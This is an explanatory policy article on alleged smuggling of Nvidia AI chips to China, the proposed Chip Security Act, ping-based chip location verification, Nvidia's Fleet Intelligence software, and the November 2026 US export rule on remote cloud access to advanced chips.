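On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Supermicro, the server maker in Bloomberg's doubtful 2018 story about implanted chips. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that, according to prosecutors, they arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company from 2024 onwards, intending the servers to go to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H200 and B200 GPUs. Exporting these to China required an American licence, but exporting them to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand did not at the time.

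Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan, which shipped them to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Supermicro's auditors were supposed to check that the buyer still had the machines. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the conspirators filled a rented warehouse with non-working copies, and cameras recorded people loosening labels with hair dryers and putting serial numbers on the dummies. One auditor allegedly spent the inspection enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, while Sun supplied photographs of the fake servers.

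About $500 million of the shipments, around a fifth by value, were made in a few weeks of spring 2025. A planned American rule would have required licences for shipments to Southeast Asia from the middle of May, and Liaw allegedly wrote to the buyer, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The Trump administration scrapped the rule. If the message is genuine, it suggests that a licence requirement would have made the scheme harder.

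Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment also accused him of lying to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the supposedly stored servers. His plea is strong evidence that some servers were smuggled, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

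The $2.5 billion covers all the servers the group allegedly sold to the Southeast Asian company, but investigators may have traced only some of them to China. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), James Barnacle of the FBI's New York office accused the men of diverting "hundreds of servers". An eight-GPU server of these types costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $2.5 billion would buy about 5,000 to 8,000. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went through a company in Thailand to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

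### Other prosecutions

Alan Hao Hsu of Texas had already pleaded guilty in a smaller smuggling case involving $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors said that his company was a shell with almost no assets, that more than $50 million in wire transfers linked to China funded the scheme, and that the shipping papers described the chips as adapters and ordinary computer servers. They also said they had stopped about $100 million of GPUs from leaving the country.

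In October 2026, the FBI arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in California. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and an FBI official accused him of selling to the Chinese government. No court has yet tested those claims.

| Case | Value | Position in early December 2026 |
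|---|---|---|
| Hsu and his company | $160 million of GPUs | Guilty pleas |
| Supermicro associates | About $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Charged |
| Megaspeed | At least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware imported, amount diverted unknown | On the Entity List and under investigation, but not charged |

The Justice and Commerce departments said in November that they had charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At least two guilty pleas now contradict that. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many chips are smuggled.

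### Megaspeed and the Entity List

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, and by November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg called it the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips.

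These figures describe purchases, which may have been legal. The nonprofit research group C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of purchases to Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the group's separate study of regional trade routes from 2022 to 2025 identified only $13.4 million of restricted processors and related GPUs. Megaspeed is large enough to have diverted far more than that, but its size doesn't prove that it did.

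The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments issued a joint statement in November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed in it, as The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes.

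On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American-controlled goods. BIS will normally refuse such licences. Its notice cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. This is much weaker than a finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the notice did not identify the chips or their possible recipients.

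Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and arrange a full count of its GPUs. Apex, another listed company, belongs to Alibaba and buys computing capacity for it in Southeast Asia. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

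Huang has said that Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs. This would be useful evidence if Nvidia published the method and the date. The method matters because counting boxes or serial numbers in the Supermicro warehouse would also have given the right total. In April 2026, Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended the company's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. That is enough for about 27,000 to 34,000 accelerators at 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each, so any count from before then may be out of date.

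There is also some doubt about the ban's reach. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the listing omits the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The omission could matter because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's leading chips in Taiwan. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that supplying any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever it was made, and a Commerce official said other rules already cover AI chips shipped abroad.

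### Why Washington moved in November

BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, and the Megaspeed investigation had been running for about two years. Pressure on the department then rose suddenly on 12 November, when Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom some American officials suspect of spying for China. The attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion about her, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China calls the accusation groundless.

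The affair made the slow investigation politically embarrassing, though it is not evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for leaving the company off the list and asked whether Nvidia had known who its customers really were. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed was listed the same day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang.

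Prosecutors are also examining whether companies linked to Alice Huang helped smuggle Supermicro products. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer, and the inquiry may end without charges, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*.

Nvidia's loss of political influence matters more to the Chip Security Act than the details of the affair. In 2025 the company, with White House support, led a successful campaign to remove another chip bill from the annual defence act. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was still needed to include the Chip Security Act in that year's defence package. Negotiators also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

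As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill or voted on it, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Its chances were good because Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made few changes to the chip bills.

### What the Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House of Representatives. It mainly covered hardware in export categories 3A090 and 4A090. It would therefore apply to exported TPUs and Trainium chips as well as GPUs, if they are powerful enough. CSIS notes that the draft excluded consumer hardware and edge devices, such as small computers that run AI inside cameras.

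The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a longer version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

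The department could require periodic on-site audits, accept formal statements from companies about where their chips are, or require the chips to answer signals over a network. Company statements are cheap but would be a weak defence by themselves. In the Supermicro case, the buyer's executives allegedly helped to provide false documents, and a company willing to do that would probably also sign a false statement about where its chips are.

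The bill would also require companies to report certain problems to BIS. According to the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), companies would have to report signs of tampering. They would also have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This rule is demanding because it applies even if no one knows that a crime has happened. For example, a company with 5,000 GPUs that stopped responding would have to report the failure if it continued beyond that time.

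The bill also orders a study of stronger mechanisms, due two years after the law takes effect. The Commerce Department could then take up to two more years to require them. If the act becomes law in December 2026, the basic checks would be due by December 2027, but stronger ones might not be required until December 2030. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic checks and one year for the study.

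Rehman, who says she has no legal background, criticises these delays and the word "periodic". She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice so that companies can't prepare. The Supermicro case supports her argument, because staging a warehouse takes time. "Periodic" allows BIS to choose random dates but doesn't require it to.

The Act would not require manufacturers to build in an off-switch, and CSIS reports that the draft prohibits features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. A smuggled GPU could therefore keep working in China after BIS learned it was missing. The Act's main effect would be to help BIS or the supplier stop further sales to a customer whose first shipment had disappeared.

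### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends back the signed number. The landmark checks the signature and records the round-trip time. As in attestation, the signature shows that the answer is genuine, and the random number shows that it is new.

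The round-trip time, t, has two parts. If the chip is at distance d and the signal travels at speed v, the journey there and back takes 2d / v. Signing the message and passing it through network equipment add some further delay, p:

t = 2d / v + p

It follows that d = v × (t − p) / 2. The landmark may not know v or p exactly, but the signal can't travel faster than light, c, and the extra delay can't be less than zero. The greatest possible distance is therefore:

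d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 kilometres of distance. If a chip responds to a landmark in Singapore after 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a signal would need at least 17.3 milliseconds to get there and back.

A 10-millisecond answer does not show which country the chip is in, because the circle around Singapore includes Malaysia, Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City. It may still be enough for export control, since the purpose is to show that the chip is not in China. The nearest large part of China is the island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer within about 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland.

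A slow response proves very little about a chip's location. If the response takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres from the landmark, a range that includes most of China, but a chip in Singapore behind a congested network could respond just as slowly. The landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the shortest result, because congestion can only add time. If even the shortest response time is too long, someone needs to investigate.

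Replies sent over ordinary optical fibre also take longer than the formula suggests, because light travels through fibre at only about 200,000 kilometres a second and cables rarely follow a straight line. Bangkok is about 1,430 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need more than 14 milliseconds to answer over fibre and would fail a 13-millisecond test. Officials could use the lower speed in the formula to get a tighter limit, but a smuggler with a radio link could then pass the test from farther away, because radio waves travel through air at almost the speed of light. Putting another landmark near Bangkok would be safer. A chip that answered that landmark in two milliseconds would have to be within 300 kilometres of it.

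A useful network therefore needs many landmarks close to the approved data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS researchers also suggested that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Even if both figures are several times too low, the cost would be tiny compared with the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

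### Relays and stolen keys

The obvious way to cheat is to put a relay near the landmark. A smuggler who moves a GPU to Shenzhen could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to receive messages meant for it. The computer can accept the random number at once but can't sign it, because the key is in the GPU, so it has to send the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply. The signal still travels at least 2,600 kilometres each way, and the relay adds its own delay. Wherever the smuggler puts the relay, the route through it cannot be shorter than the direct route to the chip.

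A smuggler can always make a chip seem farther from a landmark by delaying the chip's reply. Officials therefore can't use a landmark in Hong Kong to prove that a chip has left southern China, since a smuggler could delay the reply from a chip in Shenzhen. They need a landmark near where the chip is supposed to be, and the chip must reply to it quickly.

A stolen key defeats the method. The smuggler could copy it to a cheap computer in Singapore, which would sign each number within a millisecond or two while the GPU worked in Shenzhen. The formula would then give the position of the computer instead of the GPU. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel processors but not from an Nvidia GPU, which would probably require a different attack.

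If every GPU has its own key, a smuggler with 1,000 GPUs must extract 1,000 keys, perhaps damaging some of the chips. A weakness that software could exploit on every chip, or the theft of the manufacturer's signing key, would be much worse. The location key also has to be inside the GPU. If it were in the host processor, a smuggler could leave the host in Singapore and send the GPUs to China.

Servers that are switched off can't answer a ping test, and new ones may sit in a warehouse for months until a building has enough power. The buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly claimed to be storing servers that had already gone to China. A system that exempted stored servers would need a strict time limit and inspections, or smugglers would claim that the servers they had diverted were in storage.

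### Inspecting an air-gapped facility

Chips in an air-gapped facility can't respond to a landmark server because no network connects them to it. Opening a connection for location checks would weaken the protection the air gap provides. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that supports the Act, therefore presents on-site audits as the option for offline sites. American agencies that use chips at home would not need these audits, since the Act covers only chips sent abroad, but an allied defence ministry with an air-gapped cloud probably would.

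Inspectors should do more than read labels, because a dummy server may have a convincing serial number. An inspector could bring a small trusted computer, connect it directly to selected accelerators and have each one sign a random number. A dummy server would fail this test. The facility could run the test on a separate maintenance network and keep the inspector's computer afterwards, so that no classified data left the building.

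Inspectors do not need to test every chip. Suppose a site should have 10,000 GPUs but 5 per cent are fakes. If an inspector tests 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are genuine is about 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6 per cent, so the inspector would find at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were fakes, it would take about 300 tests to reach the same confidence.

This calculation works only if the inspector chooses the GPUs and the operator can't predict the choice. It also requires BIS to have enough inspectors, but Transformer describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. A foreign ministry may refuse to let American officials into a secret site. A jointly trusted inspector or tamper-evident cameras might be a compromise, but BIS would then depend more on the ministry's cooperation than it does on a commercial data centre's.

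### The industry's objections

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of whether the technology worked before Congress made it compulsory. Nobody had tested it on hundreds of thousands of chips across many companies and countries, and designers usually need two to three years to make a major change to a chip.

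Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who sponsored the House bill and once designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia had already built much of the technology needed for tracking into its chips. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster has since said that Nvidia privately told him tracking was technically feasible while the industry was opposing the bill, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop".

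Developers have demonstrated ping-based checks on H100s with landmarks in Google's commercial cloud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two people told Reuters that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own TPUs as a defence against theft. These examples support the claim that the basic method works, but they are weaker evidence that it would catch smugglers, because Alphabet controls its own buildings and has no reason to evade its own checks.

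Companies also worry about new vulnerabilities, since any code that communicates with the outside can contain mistakes and a central record of chip locations would interest foreign spies. But signing a random number is much simpler than accepting commands to shut down or change a chip, and landmarks don't need to see prompts or model weights. Nvidia's public case against "kill switches" therefore mostly doesn't apply to ping tests, although it would apply to a later rule that required remote control.

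Lost trust is harder to fix with engineering. China's internet regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia in July 2025. Other governments may also dislike a chip that helps Washington monitor them, even if the check reveals only a rough location. Some may turn to Huawei, though its limited production makes switching hard for many of them for now. An accidental disclosure of a military site's chips could still damage Nvidia's reputation more than months of technical assurances could repair.

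The trade groups were right that lawmakers should not assume a prototype will work everywhere, but the bill doesn't require every chip to use the same method and lets BIS combine pings with inspections. A reasonable first step would be to require pings from connected commercial data centres, where they are cheap, and reserve scarce inspectors for chips that don't respond and for secret sites.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

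Nvidia introduced a similar requirement before the Act passed. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out computing power for AI) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. It had previously required this only of Southeast Asian firms that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which get preferred access to its chips. The announcement came shortly before Huang's appearances in Congress.

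Fleet Intelligence consists of an open-source program on the customer's servers and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program reads data such as power use, temperature and how busy each GPU is, and sends it to the cloud service. According to earlier accounts, the software also used network delays to estimate location. Customers can use the results to show BIS inspectors which chips they have and where. Nvidia can't use the software to disable a GPU, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

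TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement. This makes it harder for the industry to argue that companies can't track chips at scale. The number is still small for Nvidia, which ships at least 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month. The company has also promised physical inspections after delivery, but it has not disclosed the penalties for refusing the software or how it will check locations during an audit.

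When Nvidia launched the software, Jacobs argued that it would do little against smuggling because customers could decline to install it. The new rule closes that gap for neoclouds but does less about a company that claims to be buying servers for its own use. A smuggler can also still uninstall the software before shipping the servers. Nvidia would then know that they had stopped reporting but not where they had gone.

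The software supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations but provides cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200, which appear repeatedly in the smuggling cases, are Hopper chips. Without a signed answer from these GPUs, a dishonest operator could alter the software to report machines that are no longer there. Nvidia may be able to fix this with an update, since the H100 can already sign attestation reports.

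A government should think carefully before running Fleet Intelligence on chips used for sensitive work. The readings don't contain prompts, but a sudden rise in GPU use at a defence contractor's site could show that something important was happening. Air-gapped sites can't send the readings to Nvidia's cloud, so they would need inspections or a local version of the software that stores signed records for an inspector to collect.

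Nvidia's strongest means of enforcement is refusing to sell more chips to a neocloud whose GPUs stop reporting. It stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS put the company on the Entity List. But a GPU that stays in its approved data centre will pass the location test even if a Chinese company is using it from Beijing.

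## The US export rule of November 2026 and remote use of chips

A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia GPU may be able to rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. On 19 November 2026, BIS brought much of this business under export licensing through an interim final rule. The rule took effect immediately, with public comment open until 19 January 2027.

BIS had long treated such rentals as outside its rules. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. In October 2023 it began requiring licences to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting the chips to such a company. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore,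 Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, as National Law Review (2026) explains.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new rule but announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual arrangement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

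### What needs a licence

The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts Hong Kong as part of China, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

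The rule covers GPUs and custom accelerators in categories 3A090 and 4A090 in any data centre outside the United States. It doesn't cover data centres inside the country, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent a large cluster in Virginia without triggering the rule, although American officials can investigate a domestic operator much more easily than a foreign one.

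BIS made an exception for computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, but the supplier must report the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images or code don't qualify. Katten points out that the exception contradicts the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. A company relying on the exception would be wise to ask BIS first.

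### How to calculate TPP

TPP stands for total processing performance. The technical notes to category 3A090 define it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the speed they advertise, in trillions of operations per second, is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

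Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for data with many zeros that the chip can skip, but the definition of TPP uses the speed for ordinary, "dense" arithmetic.

Google's TPU 8t does 12,600 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 12,600 × 4, or 50,400. When a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts, so the TPU's TPP would be higher if it ran 8-bit arithmetic at more than half its 4-bit speed.

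| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Google TPU 8i | 10,100 | 4 | 40,400 | 298 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12,600 | 4 | 50,400 | 239 |

A covered customer would pass the threshold with about 2.5 per cent of a full pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips. If Nvidia's figure of 50 petaflops per Rubin GPU counts in full, 61 of those GPUs would be enough, fewer than the 72 in a single rack.

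At the 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator assumed earlier, 334 B200s need less than one megawatt. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new limit reaches much smaller operations. But the limit counts only the capacity available to covered companies, so a data centre with 100,000 GPUs can stay below it if nearly all its customers are not covered companies.

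The threshold applies to capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses it. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it and gets about 255 times as much computing. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 757 H100s could do the same work in about five months without reaching the threshold. The rule is better at slowing the training of the largest models than at stopping Chinese companies from training useful ones.

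BIS tried to prevent customers from splitting up a large order by counting capacity at "linked data centers" together if the sites share work as a single system, even over an ordinary digital connection. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each would therefore exceed the threshold. But two unrelated cloud companies might each rent 700 to the same customer without a licence. Dividing the chips this way would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but much less so for answering users' questions.

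### Checking the customer's customers

A server maker often doesn't know who will rent its machines. Under the new rule, it must get information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

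The checks also have to cover work a customer does for someone else. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a seller may need a licence if it has reason to know that a permitted customer is training or providing models for a Chinese company. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to hide behind a local intermediary. But the seller still relies on what the data centre tells it, and false documents were central to the alleged Supermicro scheme.

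These checks could be uncomfortable for a government that rents computing for sensitive work, because its cloud provider may have to tell an American supplier, and through it BIS, something about who uses the building. The rule concerns ownership and control, so the provider might be able to comply without naming the ministry or describing its work. A ministry should settle in its contract what the provider will disclose.

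It should also ask who else rents capacity in the data centre. If the operator rents too much to a Chinese company, it could have trouble getting more chips for any customer. The operator can't rely on licence exceptions, since section 744.24 allows none unless BIS says otherwise.

### Chips already abroad

The rule also covers chips that left the United States years ago. If a data centre in Japan starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", a term its regulations already used for a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country. Whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Suppliers must warn buyers of this requirement when they ship chips without a licence.

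Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they could lose future supplies even if BIS never proves a violation in court.

BIS also said that some of these rentals had been illegal all along. In its view, the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule already covered a Chinese company that bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It invited companies that had broken this rule to report themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls such claims contestable. A company that relied on the 2009 advice would have a good argument that it had no fair warning.

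Lawyers also question whether BIS has the power to regulate remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly let it control cloud access. That suggests BIS thought it might need a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law by early December.

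BIS clearly has the power to control exports, so its legal position is stronger when it makes a licence a condition of exporting a new chip than when a foreign company starts renting out a chip it already owns and only data moves. Even so, few data centre operators would want to challenge BIS's authority in court if defeat could mean losing their supply of Nvidia GPUs.

### Five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

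The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) gives an "unacceptable risk of diversion" as the reason. The commerce secretary can add more countries. BIS will decide each application separately and consider how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators.

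Such a requirement would have forced the people accused in the Supermicro case to apply to BIS for a licence before the first shipment, and probably to lie in the application. BIS would still need inspections or location checks, because a licence does not show where a server goes afterwards.

Companies with an American headquarters or parent don't need a licence for the five countries, but their supplier must send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, their ultimate parents, the products, the quantities and the TPP. Google can therefore install TPUs in its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean ministry that bought the same racks would need one. This gives foreign governments another reason to rent from an American cloud company. The exemption applies only to the country requirement, so Google would still need a licence if it provided too much computing power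 to Chinese companies there.

BIS used the same rule to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with an exception for 18 allies and limits on what most other countries could receive. A separate exception for small orders would have allowed a customer to receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

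The formal repeal removes a control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. An American company that wants to put its best model in an allied government's data centre no longer has to consider that licence, though other restrictions may apply. BIS kept its control over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so a GPU made by TSMC remains under American rules even after a foreign company builds it into a server.

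Outside the five countries, BIS mostly returned to its earlier list of places to which exports of advanced chips need a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS will generally approve applications for listed countries that are not under arms embargoes. BIS has separate arrangements for the United Arab Emirates.

### Custom chips and the foundry presumption

A company could avoid the limits on buying Nvidia GPUs by designing its own accelerator and hiring TSMC to make it. A foundry that receives the layout may not know what the finished package will contain or who will use it. Huawei allegedly obtained TSMC chips this way, through front companies.

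The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Under this rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption covers phone processors as well as AI accelerators until someone shows that it doesn't apply.

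There were two main ways to overcome it. The foundry could rely on the designer's status with BIS. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packaging company could attest that the finished package had too few transistors to be a powerful accelerator. The basic limit was 30 billion transistors, compared with 208 billion in a Blackwell GPU.

Under the November rule, a foundry or packager can no longer use the second method for a designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, one of the five newly controlled countries or a country on BIS's older lists of concern. These designers generally need to be "approved" or "authorized".

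An approved designer is one that BIS has vetted and put on a public list. The original list of January 2025 included Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, as well as Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, which help design custom accelerators. The presumption should therefore not be an obstacle for TPUs and Trainium chips. They are still controlled because of their TPP, but TSMC can be confident about who designed them.

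Authorised status is mainly for companies that have applied for approval and are waiting for a decision. It is open only to designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States. Holland & Knight point out that Israel isn't among them. Under another new provision, a foundry needs a licence to send a controlled chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

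This could affect American weapons laboratories. Sandia is testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up. Unless NextSilicon already has approved status, a foundry in Taiwan may need a licence to ship it new high-end chips, even ones meant for a laboratory in New Mexico. BIS would presumably grant the licence, but a small company has less time and money than Nvidia to spend waiting for it.

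Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies used attestations to handle orders from foreign designers quickly, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. They could lose some of those orders, but the change also makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a shell company in Singapore.

### When the user is a government

Sending a server to an American embassy or military base abroad is still an export. Section 740.11 of the regulations, known as License Exception GOV, generally lets an exporter send it without a licence if the recipient is an American agency that will use it only for official work. The exception covers military departments, diplomatic missions and contractors working for them. It can also cover a shipment to an American company abroad under a contract with the agency, which matters if the agency rents its computing.

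An embassy in Singapore should therefore still be able to receive AI chips under this exception. BIS's summary of the November rule lists no change to it. Whether the exception applies is less clear if the embassy uses a shared commercial data centre, because the exception covers chips for the embassy's use but not for the operator's other customers.

Another part of section 740.11 covers "cooperating governments", which include most NATO members, Japan and Singapore. It is of limited use for AI chips because of BIS's 2023 restrictions. When advanced chips are going to a country for which a licence is required, exporters can use the part of the exception for American agencies, but not the part for cooperating governments. Singapore's ministries should therefore assume that they now need a licence.

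Close allies rarely need the exception. With the Diffusion Rule gone, a British or Japanese ministry or military can generally buy advanced chips for its own use without a licence. The November rule changed much more for governments in the five new countries than for America's main allies.

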